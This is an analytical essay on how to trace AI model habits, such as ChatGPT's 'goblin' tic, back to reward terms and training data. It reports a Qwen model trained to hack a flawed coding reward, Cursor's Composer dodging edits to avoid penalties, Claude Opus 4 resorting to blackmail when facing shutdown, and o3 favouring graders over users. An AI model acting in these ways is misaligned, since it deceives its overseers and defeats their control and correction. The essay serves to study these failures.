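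At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked for a playful, unpretentious mentor, and OpenAI's training included a reward term to encourage that style. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response in the other settings.

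This concentration suggests where to look, but it doesn't show that the reward term is the cause. The prompt asks for whimsical language, and OpenAI accepts that this instruction explains part of the habit. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI gives only relative figures, so the habit may have been rare even at its height. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of outside tests in which basic single-turn chats never produced the word "goblin". When asked to name a creature beginning with G, with no system prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each answered "giraffe" or "gorilla" ten times out of ten. These tests are weak evidence about the Nerdy setting, but they show that people without access to a very large number of conversations can miss a 175% rise.

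### Auditing a reward without retraining

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses from reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the scores of responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of responses that didn't. The reward term for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

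This comparison estimates the gap between a term's average score on responses with the trait and its average score on responses without it. By the covariance rule, the sign of that gap shows whether slightly increasing the term's weight would make the trait more or less common. The audit needs only stored responses and their scores, so it uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a leave-one-out run, and a developer can repeat it for every term and any trait that a program can detect.

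The same rule explains how a rare word can spread unnoticed. Suppose responses with "goblin" score 0.2 higher on a reward term and β is 0.1. Raising the term's weight by 0.1 then makes the word about 22% more common, whether it started in one response in a hundred or one in a million. A casual check would reveal the increase only in the first case.

OpenAI's figure counts datasets but doesn't give the size of the gap. If the gap were +0.01 in 76 datasets and −0.10 in the other 24, the term would favour creature words in 76% of datasets but discourage them on average. The covariance also changes with the policy, so an audit of late rollouts may not apply to the updates that started the habit.

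Chance could matter too. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. A term with no preference would reach 16 or more about 1.3% of the time, so if OpenAI had compared 50 unrelated terms, the odds that at least one would do so are close to even. With several hundred datasets, chance could not plausibly explain the result. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets or terms it examined. However, the earlier finding about the Nerdy setting gave it a separate reason to suspect this term, which makes a coincidence much less likely.

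A positive gap may come from the judge rewarding the word "goblin" itself, or from it rewarding playfulness, since playful responses may mention more creatures. The distinction doesn't affect predictions of whether the word will spread, because the covariance rule uses the total association, but it matters for repairing the reward term. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in stored responses and scoring them again would show how much of the gap comes from the word itself. Other researchers tested rubric items in a similar way, by deleting the content the items required.

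The audit also can't show that training turned the gap into a trait. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can fail to pick up a real association if it is weak. It trained models on tasks where a superficial cue in the prompt went together with the need for a search tool. When the cue was aligned in every training example, models searched on 23.4% of DeepMath problems with the cue and 1.7% of those without it. At 90% alignment the difference fell from 21.7 points to 12.1, and with weaker correlations it largely disappeared. That correlation is between a prompt and a task, though, not between a word and a score.

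### Spread beyond the rewarded prompts

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the creature words also appeared without it. The company tracked how often the words appeared with and without the prompt during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

For a rare word, an equal relative rise means an equal rise in log-odds, as if training had made the model favour the word by the same amount on all prompts. The Nerdy responses would still contain most of the mentions because their rate started much higher. But a second cause acting on all prompts, such as another reward term, would also produce parallel curves. A run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report one.

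Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how a habit trained under one system prompt spreads to others, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They trained small models on answers that always mention a goblin, with the same system prompt before every example, and then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. When it was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. One model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under the others, and a second model did so in 60.1% and 50.5%.

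One proposed explanation is that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes the default character changes all the model's other characters too, while training under a prompt that evokes a distant character changes mainly that character. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, trained habits spread less to other prompts when the training prompt was further from the default, as measured in the model's internal activations. The average correlation between this distance and how confined the habits stayed was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

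This seems to count against OpenAI's account, since goblins should have appeared only under the Nerdy prompt. Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training can make goblins appear outside the prompt used in later training. They first trained some models on goblin answers without a system prompt, then on goblin answers under a specific prompt. The table gives the share of answers with a goblin, averaged over three such prompts.

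| Training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a specific prompt, by itself, left the word's rate under other prompts at 0.4%. After the first stage, the same training raised that rate from 46.4% to 68.0%. The effect of a training stage on a trait can therefore depend on earlier stages, and ablating only the last stage would make the whole 21.6-point increase look like the effect of that stage alone. ChatGPT's models go through many training stages, and OpenAI found creature words in data it used for fine-tuning, so a similar sequence is possible in those models.

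The goblin experiment may be a poor guide to reinforcement learning. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time by several methods, including GRPO with a judge's score as the reward, and measured the effect on the others. The side effects of GRPO and of supervised fine-tuning correlated at only 0.42. On average, untargeted traits moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. Some of that movement was the same whichever trait they targeted, and training with a meaningless reward would help to measure this shared part. They ran each combination once.

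Zhao and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning experiment, using a coding reward with a deliberate flaw. A response earned the full reward if it solved the problem or if it defined its own test function that ran without an error. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO under a single system prompt describing an expert programmer. The untrained model never exploited the flaw. After training, it did so in 49.8% of responses under the programmer prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade exploiting the reward. The behaviour spread beyond its training prompt at least as completely as the one OpenAI describes.

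Zhao and colleagues then added a KL penalty that compared the policy with the starting model only on responses without a system prompt. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less under all four prompts they tested, including the programmer prompt, where the penalty never applied. They suggest that the penalty made the trick too rare for training to find and reinforce. An ordinary KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the cheating, but accuracy under the programmer prompt reached only 40.7%, against 44.2% with their version and 38.0% before training. The averages come from three runs. The standard deviation for their version, 3.8 points, is larger than the 3.5-point gap between the two penalties, so the difference in accuracy is less certain than the fall in cheating.

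### After the reward was gone

OpenAI describes a loop that could keep the model using the creature words after their original source had disappeared. The reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain the word "goblin", and the word becomes more common in the model's output. OpenAI then uses some of that output as fine-tuning data, which teaches the habit again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

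A loop like this would make a later ablation misleading. Suppose a first model uses creature words in 0.1% of responses, and a reward term multiplies the odds by five, raising the rate to 0.5%. The developer fine-tunes a second model on the first one's responses, so the second begins reinforcement learning at 0.5%. Reinforcement learning then raises the rate to 2.4% if the term is still in the reward, but leaves it at 0.5% if the developer has removed the term. A leave-one-out comparison would therefore attribute only 1.9 points to the term, and the remaining 0.5% would look like something the model always did, even though most of it came from using the same term to train the first model.

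The repairs that OpenAI reports don't test the loop, because it made them together:

| Repair | What OpenAI reports afterwards |
|---|---|
| Retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removed the reward term that favoured creature words | No separate result |
| Filtered creature words out of the training data | No separate result |
| Told GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid creatures | No figures |

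The fall in mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking is not evidence about the reward, because retiring a personality changes the prompts the model receives without changing the model. If every Nerdy conversation had moved to another setting and taken on that setting's rate, mentions would have dropped by about 66% with no retraining.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. This doesn't establish that the trait outlived its reward term, because OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the term may have been active for part of that training. The fine-tuning data also contained the words. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's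 goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the instruction in full. Such an instruction can hide a trait without changing what the model learned in training.

OpenAI's causal explanation is fairly well supported for an investigation of this kind. The creature words were concentrated in one setting, the reward term for that setting scored them higher, and they became more frequent during training under that term. The evidence doesn't include a run that differs only in that term. Four runs would be enough, with the reward term present or absent and the fine-tuning data filtered or unfiltered. If the words stayed common without the term but disappeared once OpenAI also filtered the data, the data would have been maintaining the habit. These runs wouldn't show where the words in the data first came from. To find that out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training of an earlier model.

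### Other accounts from 2026

Other developers have attributed traits to a reward on less evidence. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Composer, a model that writes code in the editor Cursor. Cursor trains it on the reactions of real users and can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and Composer gradually began asking clarifying questions when it should have edited code, because a question carried no risk of a penalty. For example, if a successful edit scored 1, a failed edit scored −1 and a question scored 0, asking would score higher on average whenever an edit had less than an even chance of success. The researchers noticed the decline in editing through monitoring and changed the reward, which they say stabilised the rate of editing.

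A second problem at Cursor came from the rule for which responses to score. The training code discarded any response with an invalid tool call, so those responses never received a negative reward. Training made other failed attempts less likely but did not discourage invalid calls, and Composer began producing them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues corrected this by counting such calls as negative examples. Removing reward terms one at a time would not have located the fault, because no reward term caused it.

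Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a test scenario where it learned that it would be shut down. It did so in up to 96% of relevant scenarios, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had considered two main explanations. Misaligned rewards might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, or it might have come from the model's original training on text and survived because later training did too little to discourage it. The company now believes the second is largely responsible. A fuller version of Anthropic's account attributes the behaviour to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned from text.

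If that is right, removing reward terms would leave the blackmail rate about the same, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the terms had cancelled each other out. The obvious first check is to measure the trait in the model before reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's reports on flattery and goblins don't include this measurement.

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and that it was also expanding its alignment training. As with the goblins, doing both at once makes sense for a company that wants the behaviour gone, but it will be hard to tell which one caused any improvement.

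An audit of rewards may miss some traits completely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examine whether a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A response written to please the grader can be identical to one written to help the user. Every reward term then gives both the same score, so comparing scores can't tell them apart.

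Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set claimed that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set reversed the claims. The difference in how often the two copies used the style measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preference over the other authority's. Any effect of reading about the style cancels out. Across successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning without safety training, the difference in the grader's favour grew, while the differences for other authorities stayed small and comparatively flat.

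Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. A version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed rewards had an average difference of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues didn't vary any term of the reward, so their o3 result links the trait only to reinforcement learning as a whole. They also cite related evidence from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs that the model was aware of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.
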